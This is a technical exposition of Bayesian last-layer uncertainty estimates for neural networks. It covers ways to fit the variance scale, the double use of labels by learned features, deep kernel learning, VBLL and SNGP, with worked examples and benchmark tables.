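In the one-feature line with training inputs 1 and 2 and λ = 0.25, the loss ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + ½λw² has second derivative 5.25 in w. Moving the prediction at x = 3 by 1 requires changing the slope by 1/3, which raises the loss by 0.29 from its minimum. At x = 1 the slope must change by 1, and the loss rises by 2.63. The inverse rigidities, x²/5.25, are 1.714 at x = 3 and 0.190 at x = 1. Multiplying them by σ² = 0.25 gives the Bayesian posterior variances from the first section, 0.429 and 0.048.

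For a neural network, Bigi and colleagues keep only the last layer and arrive at

α² φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x).

In the Bayesian last-layer model, α² is the noise variance σ². They treat it as a free constant and choose it together with λ by grid search on validation data. The best λ was close to zero for networks trained without weight decay and relatively large for networks trained with it, but it had no consistent relation to early stopping. Computing ΦᵀΦ takes one pass through the training set, and each variance then takes about as much computation as one extra layer. One can also sample whole sets of output weights from the corresponding Gaussian to estimate the uncertainty of quantities that depend on several predictions at once, such as the difference between two energies.

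### Why one constant might stand in for the earlier layers

An ensemble of infinitely wide, fully trained networks would have exactly the last-layer posterior variance if the neural tangent kernel Θ were a constant multiple of the NNGP kernel K. Bigi and colleagues argue that this is roughly true. For an odd activation function such as tanh, both kernels are power series in the inner product x·x′. With L hidden layers, their leading terms differ only by the factor L + 1, and the kernels first depart from this proportionality in the cubic terms. The argument uses the kernels at initialisation, whereas the method uses trained features. In the experiments by Bigi and colleagues, however, ΦΦᵀ changed little during training, and less than the full neural tangent kernel did.

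How good the approximation is depends on the activation function. The earlier example with one training point can be repeated with the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, in place of the ReLU. With ξ = cos θ, the kernels for one hidden layer become

K = arcsin(2ξ/3)/arcsin(2/3) and Θ = K + ξ dK/dξ.

The posterior variance under Θ is then 2.2 times the last-layer variance at 90° from the training point, 2.3 times at 60° and 2.8 times at 10°. For ReLUs the ratio rose to 5.7 at 10°. A single constant can therefore account for most of the earlier layers' contribution to the variance when the activation function is smooth, but it fails close to the data with ReLUs. Bigi and colleagues mostly used SiLU, a smoothed version of the ReLU that is only roughly odd near zero.

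### How the formula did in tests

Bigi and colleagues tested the method on QM9, a dataset of energies for about 130,000 small organic molecules, computed by density functional theory, a standard approximation in quantum chemistry. They trained on 10,000 molecules, used 10,000 more for validation and tested on the rest. They then sorted the test molecules by predicted variance and averaged in groups of 100. The mean squared error in each group followed the predicted variance over several orders of magnitude. Results were similar for forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature at Australian weather stations. On Californian house prices the match improved with width, and across all their datasets 50 or more units consistently gave good results.

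They also ran the small regression benchmarks, using 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for setting the constants and 10% for testing. The NLLs were comparable with those of dropout and deep ensembles, and much better on the energy data (0.69 against 1.99 and 1.38). But their network's errors on the energy data were also three to four times smaller, and a more accurate mean improves the NLL. The last column of the table removes that effect by scoring the same predictions with one fixed variance, set in hindsight as in the earlier table for the infinite-width network. The table omits the ship-propulsion data because their error rounds to zero.

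| Dataset | RMSE | NLL, last layer | NLL, one fixed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 5.26 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.08 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Power plant | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.79 |
| Protein structure | 4.18 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Wine quality | 0.63 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.19 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Song release year | 8.91 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

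The formula never clearly beats a constant, and it does slightly worse on the power, protein and wine data. Nearly all of the performance on these benchmarks comes from the fitted scale rather than the shape. The chemistry data are better evidence for the shape, because the errors there varied over orders of magnitude and the variance followed them.

### Ways to estimate the scale

The training labels alone can supply the scale. With λ fixed, the part of the log marginal likelihood that depends on s² is

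−yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y/(2s²) − (N/2) log s².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

s² = yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y/N.

Since (K + λI)⁻¹y equals (y − μ)/λ, where μ is the vector of predictions at the training inputs, this is the same as σ² = yᵀ(y − μ)/N, the estimate from the section on width. Computing it this way doesn't require a large matrix.

Fitting the scale makes the error bars depend on the labels. In the example with labels 1 and 2, it gives s² = 0.476, so the variance at x = 3 falls from 0.429 to 0.204. With labels 10 and −10, which no line through the origin fits, it gives s² = 362 and a variance of 155 at x = 3. The label 10 is then 1.1 predictive standard deviations from the line, compared with about 22 when s² was 1.

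Held-out data give a different estimate. Suppose there are n validation points with residuals eᵢ, and let tᵢ = q(xᵢ) + λ be the unscaled variance of each label. The validation NLL is, up to a constant,

(1/2n) Σᵢ [log s² + eᵢ²/(s²tᵢ)],

which is lowest at

s² = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ²/tᵢ.

The best factor is the average of the squared residuals, each divided by its unscaled variance. If three validation points have unscaled variances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and squared residuals 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the ratios are 2, 1.5 and 2.5, and the factor is 2. With Gaussian residuals, the factor's relative standard error is √(2/n), or 14% for 100 points and 4.5% for 1,000.

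Except on the regression benchmarks, Bigi and colleagues instead averaged the predicted variances and the squared errors in groups of 100 and chose the factor that minimised the squared distance between the two sets of averages. If they computed the distance on the variances and not on their logarithms, this method would give a factor of 0.48/0.21 = 2.29 for the three points above, with each point treated as a group. The largest variances dominate such a fit, so it suits someone who cares most about the uncertain predictions.

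Leave-one-out cross-validation applies the validation formula without setting data aside. Write h for φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x) at a training input, which is its posterior variance divided by σ². Removing that point changes its residual from e to e/(1 − h) and its label variance to σ²/(1 − h). Putting these into the validation formula gives

σ² = (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ), and s² = σ²/λ.

For the same labels 1 and 2, leave-one-out gives a noise variance of 0.020 and the marginal likelihood gives 0.119. For 10 and −10, they give 168 and 90. The marginal likelihood estimates are less extreme because they also depend on the size of the fitted slope, ‖ŵ‖². Leave-one-out uses only prediction errors, so its estimate is small when the model predicts well and large when it predicts badly.

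That difference matters most when the number of features is close to the number of training points. In the earlier calculation with 100 points, 90 features and hardly any regularisation, the marginal likelihood gave an average label variance of 1.10, while the actual squared error was 11, both in units of the label noise plus misfit. The leave-one-out noise estimate is correct on average in that calculation because eᵢ² averages (1 − hᵢ) times the noise plus misfit, so the resulting label variance averages 11. As with any leave-one-out error, this holds only if the network did not learn its features from the same labels.

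The last option is to search directly for the scale with the lowest calibration error. Wilson and colleagues do this in their regression tests by repeatedly narrowing an interval around the best value. Fitting to coverage and fitting to likelihood give nearly the same scale if the standardised residuals are Gaussian, but outliers affect the likelihood estimate much more. Suppose 99 validation points behave as predicted and one has an error of ten predicted standard deviations. The likelihood estimate roughly doubles every variance, while the scale fitted to coverage hardly changes. The larger scale gives the next outlier a higher likelihood, but it makes the intervals too wide for the other 99% of inputs.

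### Why label noise needs its own constant

The formula of Bigi and colleagues has no separate term for label noise, and the sampler of Wilson and colleagues assumes noiseless labels. In each method, a single scale factor therefore has to cover both uncertainty about the function and label noise.

Suppose the labels have noise variance 1, and there are 10,000 training points and 50 features that can express the true function. Then h averages 0.005, so α² has to be about 200 for the formula to match the squared errors on labels. For an unusual input with h = 0.05, the correct label variance is 1.05, but the formula gives 10, so its interval is about three times too wide. As a measure of uncertainty about f, the fitted variance is 200 times too large at every input. This wouldn't affect a program that only ranks inputs by uncertainty, but a bandit algorithm that samples from this distribution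 would explore far too much.

This may be why the formula did worse than a constant variance on the power, protein and wine data, where the inputs probably leave much of the label unexplained. It is also why the formula suits QM9, whose labels come from a deterministic calculation and have almost no noise.

The Bayesian formula s²(q(x) + λ) does include noise, but it ties the noise to the rest of the variance through λ. The tie is right only if λ really is σ²/s². In practice λ may come from weight decay, or from a small number that someone added for numerical stability. A safer form is

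u(x) = a q(x) + b,

with a and b both chosen to minimise the validation NLL. The search is cheap because the residuals and the values of q don't change.

### Two protocols at one conference

The paper from Wilson's group and the Rich-BLL paper, both at ICML 2026, reach opposite conclusions about the plain last layer. Neither paper tests the other's protocol, so the explanation that follows is an inference from their published settings.

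| | Wilson and colleagues | *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | Fitted separately for each model in regression | 1 for every model |
| Label noise | None in the sampler | Validation error or a small grid; 0.1 for images |
| Regression labels | Apparently standardised | Centred but not rescaled |
| Last-layer width, regression | 50 to 150 | 50 |
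| Last-layer width, images | Up to 2,048 | 512 |
| Parametrisation | NTK scaling in the theory | μP, a scaling designed to keep training stable as width grows |
| Alternative to the last layer | Full linearised model, by sampling | Last layer with a prior that imitates the full model |
| Ranking score | Variance of the predicted class's probability | Variance of the output |

The choice of prior variance probably matters most. In Wilson and colleagues' toy regression problem, the last layer's scale was ten times the full model's (2,000 against 200). In their two toy classification problems, the initial noise for the sampler had a standard deviation of 27 for the last layer against 12 for the full model, and 80 against 30, which are variance ratios of about 5 and 7. They picked these values for the plots, so the exact ratios mean little, but the last layer had the larger scale in all three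 problems. A last layer with the same prior variance as the full model starts with too little uncertainty, and Rich-BLL's comparison gives both a prior variance of 1.

The meaning of a prior variance of 1 also depends on the units of the labels. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues subtracted the mean from the labels but did not rescale them, so the same prior applied to concrete strength and wine scores, whose typical errors differ about eightfold in the table above. The meaning also depends on whether the output layer includes the factor 1/√r. With 50 features of size about 1, the function's prior variance is about 50 without the factor and about 1 with it. Fitting the scale removes both dependences.

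The noise variance also seems to have been too small in some of these comparisons. On concrete, the plain trained network, which has no posterior variance, had an NLL of 4.77. If its constant variance had been the right size, that NLL would imply a root mean squared error of 28, more than five times the error in the table above, so its noise variance must have been far too low. If the last-layer model used a similarly low value, any method that added variance would have improved its score, regardless of how the added variance varied across inputs.

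Bigi and colleagues fitted both constants of a plain last layer on validation data. Their NLLs on concrete and energy were within 0.06 of Rich-BLL's, and were lower than those of the plain last layer with prior variance 1 by 0.30 and 0.23. This tentatively suggests that tuning would have removed most of Rich-BLL's lead in likelihood on those two datasets, though the networks, training and data splits were different.

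The bandit results also depend on scale, because Thompson sampling uses the size of the variance and not just how it ranks the actions. In those experiments the prior variance was again 1, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues reset the noise variance during the run to the average of recent squared prediction errors. A program that keeps choosing familiar actions will predict their rewards well. This lowers its noise estimate and therefore its posterior variance, so it explores even less. Rich-BLL has the same feedback loop but starts from a larger prior variance.

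The overall scale of the variance can't explain differences in ranking scores, such as Rich-BLL's lead in telling white wines from red, but a change in λ can. If Rich-BLL's prior covariance, I + AᵀA, were 5I, the method would be a plain last layer with λ divided by 5. The experiment can't separate the effect of a smaller λ from a real improvement in the variance's shape, because it didn't test the plain last layer with a larger prior variance, which would have lowered λ.

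For image classifiers, the ranking scores of Wilson and colleagues are only approximately independent of the variance's scale, because the variance of a probability is bounded. In a two-class problem, an input whose output has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1 has a probability variance of about 0.006. An input whose output has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 has a probability variance of about 0.005, so the first input ranks as more uncertain. Multiplying both output variances by 100 changes the probability variances to about 0.14 and 0.20, which reverses the order. The order doesn't depend on the scale when the output variances are small enough, which was probably the case for the language model, where both samplers started from noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

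The two papers agree more closely when scale is set aside. Both found that accounting for the earlier layers helped somewhat in detecting unfamiliar images, with exceptions in Wilson's results. They disagree mainly about likelihood and calibration in regression, where the scale matters most. To settle this, one could fit a, b and λ separately for the plain last layer, Rich-BLL and the full linearised model, using the same networks and validation data.

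### What one constant can't repair

A single factor makes the variances right on average, but they can still be wrong for particular kinds of input. Suppose 90% of the validation points are close to the training data and have the correct unscaled variance, while the other 10% are unusual inputs whose variance is four times too small. The likelihood estimate of the factor is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. After scaling, the 90% intervals cover 94% of the ordinary points and 65% of the unusual ones. Overall coverage is 91%, so a check of average coverage would miss the problem. Fitting a separate factor for each group, or plotting squared error against predicted variance in groups as Bigi and colleagues do, would reveal it.

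If the validation set contains no unusual inputs at all, the factor is 1, and 90% intervals for such inputs cover only 59%.

Even when the posterior variance has the correct shape, ordinary validation data barely constrain its scale a, the factor on q. Most of these labels lie near the training data, so they mostly test the noise variance, which they determine precisely. But a sets the size of the error bars far from the data. At an unfamiliar input where the posterior variance v is 5σ², doubling a raises the label variance from 6σ² to 11σ².

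There is little evidence that a scale fitted under one set of conditions also works under others. Bigi and colleagues trained a network with 128 units per layer on Californian houses far from the ocean and fitted both constants there. For houses near the ocean, the variances were larger, as they should be, and still matched the squared errors. This test covers only one shift in one dataset, along one input variable.

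Fitting the scale on whole held-out groups, such as one region or one family of molecules, is a closer substitute for fitting it on unfamiliar data. The groups should differ from the training data about as much as the inputs the model will be used on. The estimate is less precise, though. If errors within a group rise and fall together, ten groups of a thousand points each give an estimate of the scale about as precise as one from ten independent points, to within roughly 45%.

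## When the features have been learned from the same data

The formula for the posterior variance assumes that the features were fixed before any labels were seen. This is true of random hidden layers and nearly true in the linear regime, where the features barely change, but it isn't true of most trained networks. Training changes the features to fit the labels, so the last-layer kernel at the end of training differs from the one at initialisation in a way that depends on the labels. The Bayesian regression on the last layer then uses the same labels again.

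### Using the labels twice

The damage can be calculated exactly in an extreme case. Suppose the true function is a weighted sum of 50 known functions u₁(x), …, u₅₀(x), and there are 200 training points. A network has a single last-layer unit, φ(x) = Σ bᵢuᵢ(x), and outputs wφ(x). Training chooses the weights bᵢ by least squares, so φ is already the best fit to the labels, and regressing the same labels on φ gives w = 1.

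With λ close to zero, the last-layer model has one unknown number, and its posterior variance averages σ²/200 = 0.005σ² over the training inputs. The actual squared error of f at those inputs is 50σ²/200 = 0.25σ², the error of a fit with 50 unknowns. The posterior variance is 50 times too small because it includes the uncertainty in w but not in the bᵢ.

The last-layer model also underestimates the noise. The squared residuals sum to 150σ² on average, and the model divides them by 199 because it counts only one fitted parameter. Its estimate of the noise variance is therefore about 0.75σ², while the mean squared error on new labels at the same inputs is 1.25σ². Nominal 90% intervals for those labels cover about 80%. Leave-one-out cross-validation on the last layer doesn't reveal the problem, because it holds φ fixed and gives an error of 0.76σ². Relearning φ without each left-out point would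 give about 1.33σ².

In this example the full linearised model is right. The gradients with respect to the bᵢ are the functions wuᵢ(x), so the model has 50 free directions. Its variance averages 0.25σ², and it divides the residual sum of squares by 150. This example is a better argument for including every layer than the variance ordering at fixed features, because the larger variance is also the correct one here. Real networks are less extreme. They have many last-layer features that training has only partly fitted to the labels, and a linearisation covers only small changes to those features.

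### Input directions that the features discard

The last-layer variance depends on x only through φ(x), so two inputs with the same features have the same variance, whatever σ² and s² are. Suppose one input variable, x₂, is zero throughout the training set. The gradient of the data loss with respect to the first-layer weights that multiply x₂ is then zero, so weight decay shrinks those weights to zero. A test input with x₂ = 100 therefore gets the same error bar as it would with x₂ = 0.

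The variance of the full linearised model does reflect the change. The gradient with respect to each of those first-layer weights is proportional to x₂, which is zero at every training input, so the data don't constrain those weights and the variance grows like x₂².

Good training often drops directions from the features, since a classifier of photographs should ignore the lighting. But fitting the training labels doesn't require keeping a direction that matters only for inputs outside the training set. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied the severe form, "feature collapse", in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of training points. They trained image classifiers with a Gaussian process on top of the features and tested whether its uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images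 from house numbers. One method had an accuracy of 93.6% but an AUROC of 0.498, about chance. With features constrained to preserve distances, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.959. The constrained version also used a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

### Greater width does not restore the fixed kernel

In the infinite-width theory of the earlier sections, the features stop changing during training as the network widens. This result depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with width.

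Suppose a network has one hidden layer of r units, output (1/√r) Σ wⱼhⱼ(x), and a learning rate that doesn't depend on r. The gradient with respect to each unit's incoming weights carries a factor 1/√r, so those weights move a distance of order 1/√r, and in the infinite-width limit the features stay as they were at random initialization. If the output is instead scaled by 1/r and the learning rate is multiplied by r, the two factors cancel, and each unit's weights move a distance that doesn't depend on the width. The output also changes at a finite rate, since it averages the changes from r units.

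Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this scaling to deep networks and called it the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. They also proved that, for a broad family of scalings, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both, unless training diverges or leaves the function unchanged. The NTK scaling gives a fixed kernel. So does the standard scaling in common software, which is stable at large width only if the learning rate shrinks like 1/r. Ordinary finite networks with the standard scaling do learn features, however. On word embeddings and on learning new characters from a few examples, the feature-learning limit beat both the fixed kernels and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they widened.

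As width grows under μP, the network's kernel converges to one shaped by the labels. Retraining at twice the width, one of the checks suggested earlier, can therefore give stable variances even though the labels have been used twice. Ensembles don't help much at very large width either. Yang and Hu show that the network's starting function is zero in any feature-learning limit, so an ensemble loses the random initial functions that give an NTK ensemble its spread.

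A last-layer model has uncertainty only along the directions its features span, so it matters how varied the learned features are. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compared scalings on three-layer networks of increasing width. Under the standard scaling, the features stayed close to their starting values. Under the integrable parametrisation, they moved but became less diverse as width increased. Under μP, the features were both learned and diverse.

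### Training the features by marginal likelihood

If the problem is that ordinary training ignores uncertainty, an obvious response is to train the features on the Bayesian model's objective, the marginal likelihood. Deep kernel learning does this for a network whose features feed a Gaussian process, and a last-layer model is the special case with a linear kernel. Early advocates of deep kernel learning argued that the marginal likelihood would automatically limit the model's complexity.

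Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argued that maximising the marginal likelihood often fails to prevent overfitting. Their proof sets the kernel scale to its optimal value, s² = yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y/N. The data-fit term then equals −N/2 whatever the kernel, so the log marginal likelihoods of two fitted kernels can differ only in the determinant term. They concluded that training mainly shrinks the determinant by making all the training points highly correlated. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 points, the deep kernel gave a jagged fit that extrapolated wildly, and the same network trained on squared error overfitted less.

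Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, whose authors include the method's inventors, found a gap in this argument. The fitted s² itself depends on the kernel. Substituting it back leaves

−(N/2) log[yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y/N] − ½ log det(K + λI),

up to a constant, and the first term still rewards fitting the data. If only the determinant mattered, they point out, an ordinary RBF kernel would always learn an enormous length scale and fit nearly straight lines, which doesn't happen.

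The correction is right, but it doesn't stop a flexible network from overfitting. Suppose the network has one last-layer feature, and it equals the label at every training input. Under the prior, the N training labels then have only the noise variance σ² in every direction except that of the observed label vector. As σ² goes to zero, the log marginal likelihood grows without limit, like −((N − 1)/2) log σ². Fit and complexity improve together, and the model's predictive uncertainty goes to zero. An RBF kernel with one length scale can't memorise labels this way. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* had already warned in 2019 that this kind of training tends to push the noise variance towards zero.

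The 2021 experiments don't depend on the disputed proof. In one, Ober and colleagues predicted age from 23,708 photographs of faces, starting from a pretrained ResNet-18 and training all the parameters to maximize a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Raising the batch size from 100 to 200 improved the bound from 1.03 to 1.43 per data point but worsened the test NLL from 4.7 to 10.4. With the pretrained network frozen, the NLL at the larger batch size was 5.4, though with a standard error of 4.8 over three runs. The result was clearer on CIFAR-10, where raising the batch size from 100 to 500 increased the test NLL from 1.13 to 1.45 with joint training but reduced it from 1.14 to 1.07 with the network frozen. The plain networks did worse than all of these, with NLLs of 2.05 or more on CIFAR-10 and about 49 on the faces. Ober and colleagues infer that the noise from small batches, rather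 than the marginal likelihood, accounts for much of deep kernel learning's success.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues report no new experiments. They agree that a higher marginal likelihood does not always mean better performance on new data, and they recommend choosing the training method case by case. Their suggestions include pretraining the network and then freezing it, and using the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores some of the labels after conditioning on the rest and so rewards prediction more directly.

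### Tests with a gap in the training data

Overconfidence from learned features shows up most clearly when the test inputs lie in a gap in the training data. Ober and Rasmussen tested their last-layer models on nine small regression datasets, using both ordinary random splits and splits that leave such a gap. The table gives the test NLL on two of the datasets for networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. The last variant integrates over the noise variance and tunes its priors on validation data.

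| How the model was trained | Ship propulsion, ordinary | Ship propulsion, gap | Energy, ordinary | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −5.70 | 61 | 0.82 | 6.6 |
| Plain training, then Bayesian last layer | −6.65 | 42 | 0.71 | 5.9 |
| Marginal likelihood with weight penalty | −8.58 | 12,295 | 0.69 | 96 |
| Marginal likelihood, noise variance integrated out | −7.96 | 2.3 | 0.54 | 3.9 |

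On the ship data, the third model was the best of the four on ordinary splits and by far the worst on the gap. Its predictions on the gap had a root mean squared error of 0.01, against 0.03 for the plain network, so the variances caused the failure. The standard error of the 12,295 is 7,478, which suggests that a few splits failed badly. The last model avoided this failure even though it also learned its features from the marginal likelihood, so the treatment of the noise variance matters at least as much as the choice of objective.

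Overfitting was visible even without a gap in the data. On the concrete data, the last model's error was 2.07 on the training set and 4.78 on the test set. If the 50 features had been fixed in advance, the two errors would have differed by only about 6%, according to the random-feature formulas in the section on width.

Watson, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks*, found the same pattern under larger shifts. They trained last-layer models by marginal likelihood and tested them on predicting a motor's torque from robot data. One robot arm (Sarcos) had a range of poses missing from the training data, and another (WAM) moved faster at test time than in training. The table shows the test NLL of leaky ReLU networks on these tasks and two ordinary benchmarks.

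| Model | Sarcos, gap | WAM, gap | Concrete | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | 380 | 379 | 3.09 | 2.77 |
| Last layer with a prior on slopes | 52 | 35 | 2.97 | 2.77 |
| Plain regularised network | 199 | 40 | 3.04 | 2.77 |
| Deep ensemble | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Gaussian process, RBF kernel | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.08 | 2.76 |

The models perform almost the same on the ordinary benchmarks. On the gaps, the Bayesian last layer did worse than a plain network with no posterior variance. On Sarcos, the Bayesian last layer's root mean squared error was 3.69, against 2.75 for the Gaussian process, a difference far too small to explain its 75-fold worse NLL.

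The second row shows the remedy that Watson and colleagues propose. The slope of a last-layer model's output with respect to its input is also Gaussian, with a variance that the features determine. They add a penalty that keeps this distribution close to a broad prior at randomly shifted copies of the training inputs. This forces the network to keep features that would allow the function to bend between data points. The method assumes that someone can say how steep the function might be, and they found that the best way to set that prior differed between regression and active learning. Even with the penalty, the gap results were well behind those of the ensemble and the Gaussian process.

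### A distribution over the last layer during training

The most direct way to remove the double counting is to treat the earlier weights as Bayesian too. Ober and colleagues sampled all the weights of their deep kernel model with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each gradient step. The error on the face data fell from about 0.4 to 0.16, and the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.13, compared with 0.18 for a plain network sampled the same way. This approach requires storing many copies of the network and running them all for each prediction.

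Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, kept a single network and trained it together with a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, with mean ŵ and covariance P. For regression their method, VBLL, maximises

Σₙ [log N(yₙ | φ(xₙ)ᵀŵ, σ²) − φ(xₙ)ᵀPφ(xₙ)/(2σ²)] − KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far this Gaussian lies from the prior. The objective splits into one term per data point, so it works with small batches.

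When P and ŵ are those of the exact posterior, this sum equals the log marginal likelihood, so maximizing it rewards fitting features to labels in the same way. Harrison and colleagues fix the prior variance, add weight decay on the features and a prior on the noise, and observe that small-batch noise prevents the posterior from becoming too narrow. The method relies on these restraints being strong enough. VBLL had a better NLL than a last-layer model trained on the exact marginal likelihood on Boston housing (2.55 against 2.90), yacht and power. It had a worse NLL on concrete (3.22 against 3.09) and energy (1.37 against 0.69), and the same on wine.

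The image experiments used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR and compared several remedies. The AUROC columns show how well each method distinguishes CIFAR images from images of house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.107 | 0.799 |
| VBLL, trained with the network | 0.022 | 0.969 | 0.040 | 0.849 |
| VBLL, added after training | 0.024 | 0.943 | 0.063 | 0.843 |
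| Last-layer Laplace, added after training | 0.010 | 0.965 | 0.210 | 0.834 |
| SNGP (distance-preserving features) | 0.017 | 0.960 | 0.030 | 0.846 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.947 | 0.041 | 0.812 |

Training the distribution with the network gave better results than adding it afterwards. A method's calibration on one dataset is a poor guide to its calibration on another. The Laplace approximation had the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10 but the highest on CIFAR-100, where its error was twice that of the unmodified network.

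### Features that preserve distances

SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, tackles discarded directions. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, require the features h to satisfy

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

with both constants positive. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. To get it they use residual layers, which compute x + g(x), and limit the size of the weight matrices in g. If g changes by at most a fraction α < 1 of any change in its input, then by the triangle inequality each layer shrinks distances by a factor of at least 1 − α and stretches them by at most 1 + α. These bounds multiply with depth. Ten layers with α = 0.5 guarantee only L₁ = 0.001 and L₂ = 58, so a deep network could still come close to collapse without violating the condition.

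The output layer is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel on h, whose variance rises with distance from the training features. SNGP approximates this process with a finite number of random cosine features, which makes it a Bayesian last layer again, and it can therefore suffer from the variance starvation described earlier. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on a one-dimensional problem. Its error bars away from the data were wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million they were as narrow as the error bars near the data. Their method, DUE, replaces the cosine features with a small set of representative points, and its error bars away from the data stayed wide.

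Both methods assume that distance between inputs is meaningful. Liu and colleagues ask for a distance that reflects meaning, such as the similarity of two sentences, but the constraint on the layers refers to ordinary distances between vectors. The labels are also still used twice, because training still chooses the features to fit them. A follow-up by Liu and colleagues, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), describes distance from the training data as a complement to distance from the decision boundary. Gillis and Trappenberg, surveying the field in 2026, rate DUE and similar single-network methods as top-tier at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty.

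### Fresh labels for the last layer

Another option is to train the network on one part of the data and fit the last layer on the other. In the example with 50 known functions, suppose φ comes from 200 labels and the regression uses 200 new labels at the same inputs. The residuals now include the error in φ, so the noise estimate is about 1.25σ² and intervals for labels have the right average width. Leave-one-out errors and the marginal likelihood of the new labels are also valid, because the features don't depend on those labels.

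However, the posterior variance of f is still about σ²/200. Fresh labels can be used to estimate the average error in φ, but the last-layer model treats that error as noise, so a bandit or active-learning program that relies on v gains little. Accuracy also falls if the fresh labels have to come out of the original 200. With 100 labels for each step, the squared error on new labels rises from 1.25σ² to about 1.5σ².

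### Features from other data

Large pretrained networks change this trade-off because their features were learned from other data. Harrison and colleagues used frozen features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 10 to 1,000 training reviews, their Bayesian last layers had markedly lower NLL and ECE than an ordinary small network on the same features.

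Most recently, Marković and colleagues compared their last-layer method with VBLL and with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling, with both baselines tuned under the same protocol. They used DINOv3, a family of image networks pretrained without labels. On frozen features from the largest network, their method had the best accuracy and NLL on all five classification tasks. On the smallest network, it led on only two. The result supports Bayesian last layers on strong pretrained features, but the difference between VBLL and their method shows that the choice of approximation matters.

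They also fine-tuned a whole DINOv3 network on ImageNet, which again uses the labels twice. Before each batch, their method adds a variance q to every weight, which also allows for the best last-layer weights drifting as the features change. If each batch contributes precision a along some direction, the variance there settles near √(q/a) instead of shrinking to zero. With a = 1 and q = 0.0001, it stays near 0.01, whereas without q it would be 0.0001 after 10,000 batches. The method matched the baseline's final accuracy and NLL in half the time, and VBLL did not match them within the same budget. The variance floor keeps the posterior from collapsing, but its height depends on the tuned constant q, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the learned features are.

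Adlam and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their Gaussian process on pretrained features was better calibrated than an ordinary output layer, but not after they fine-tuned the features on the task's own data.
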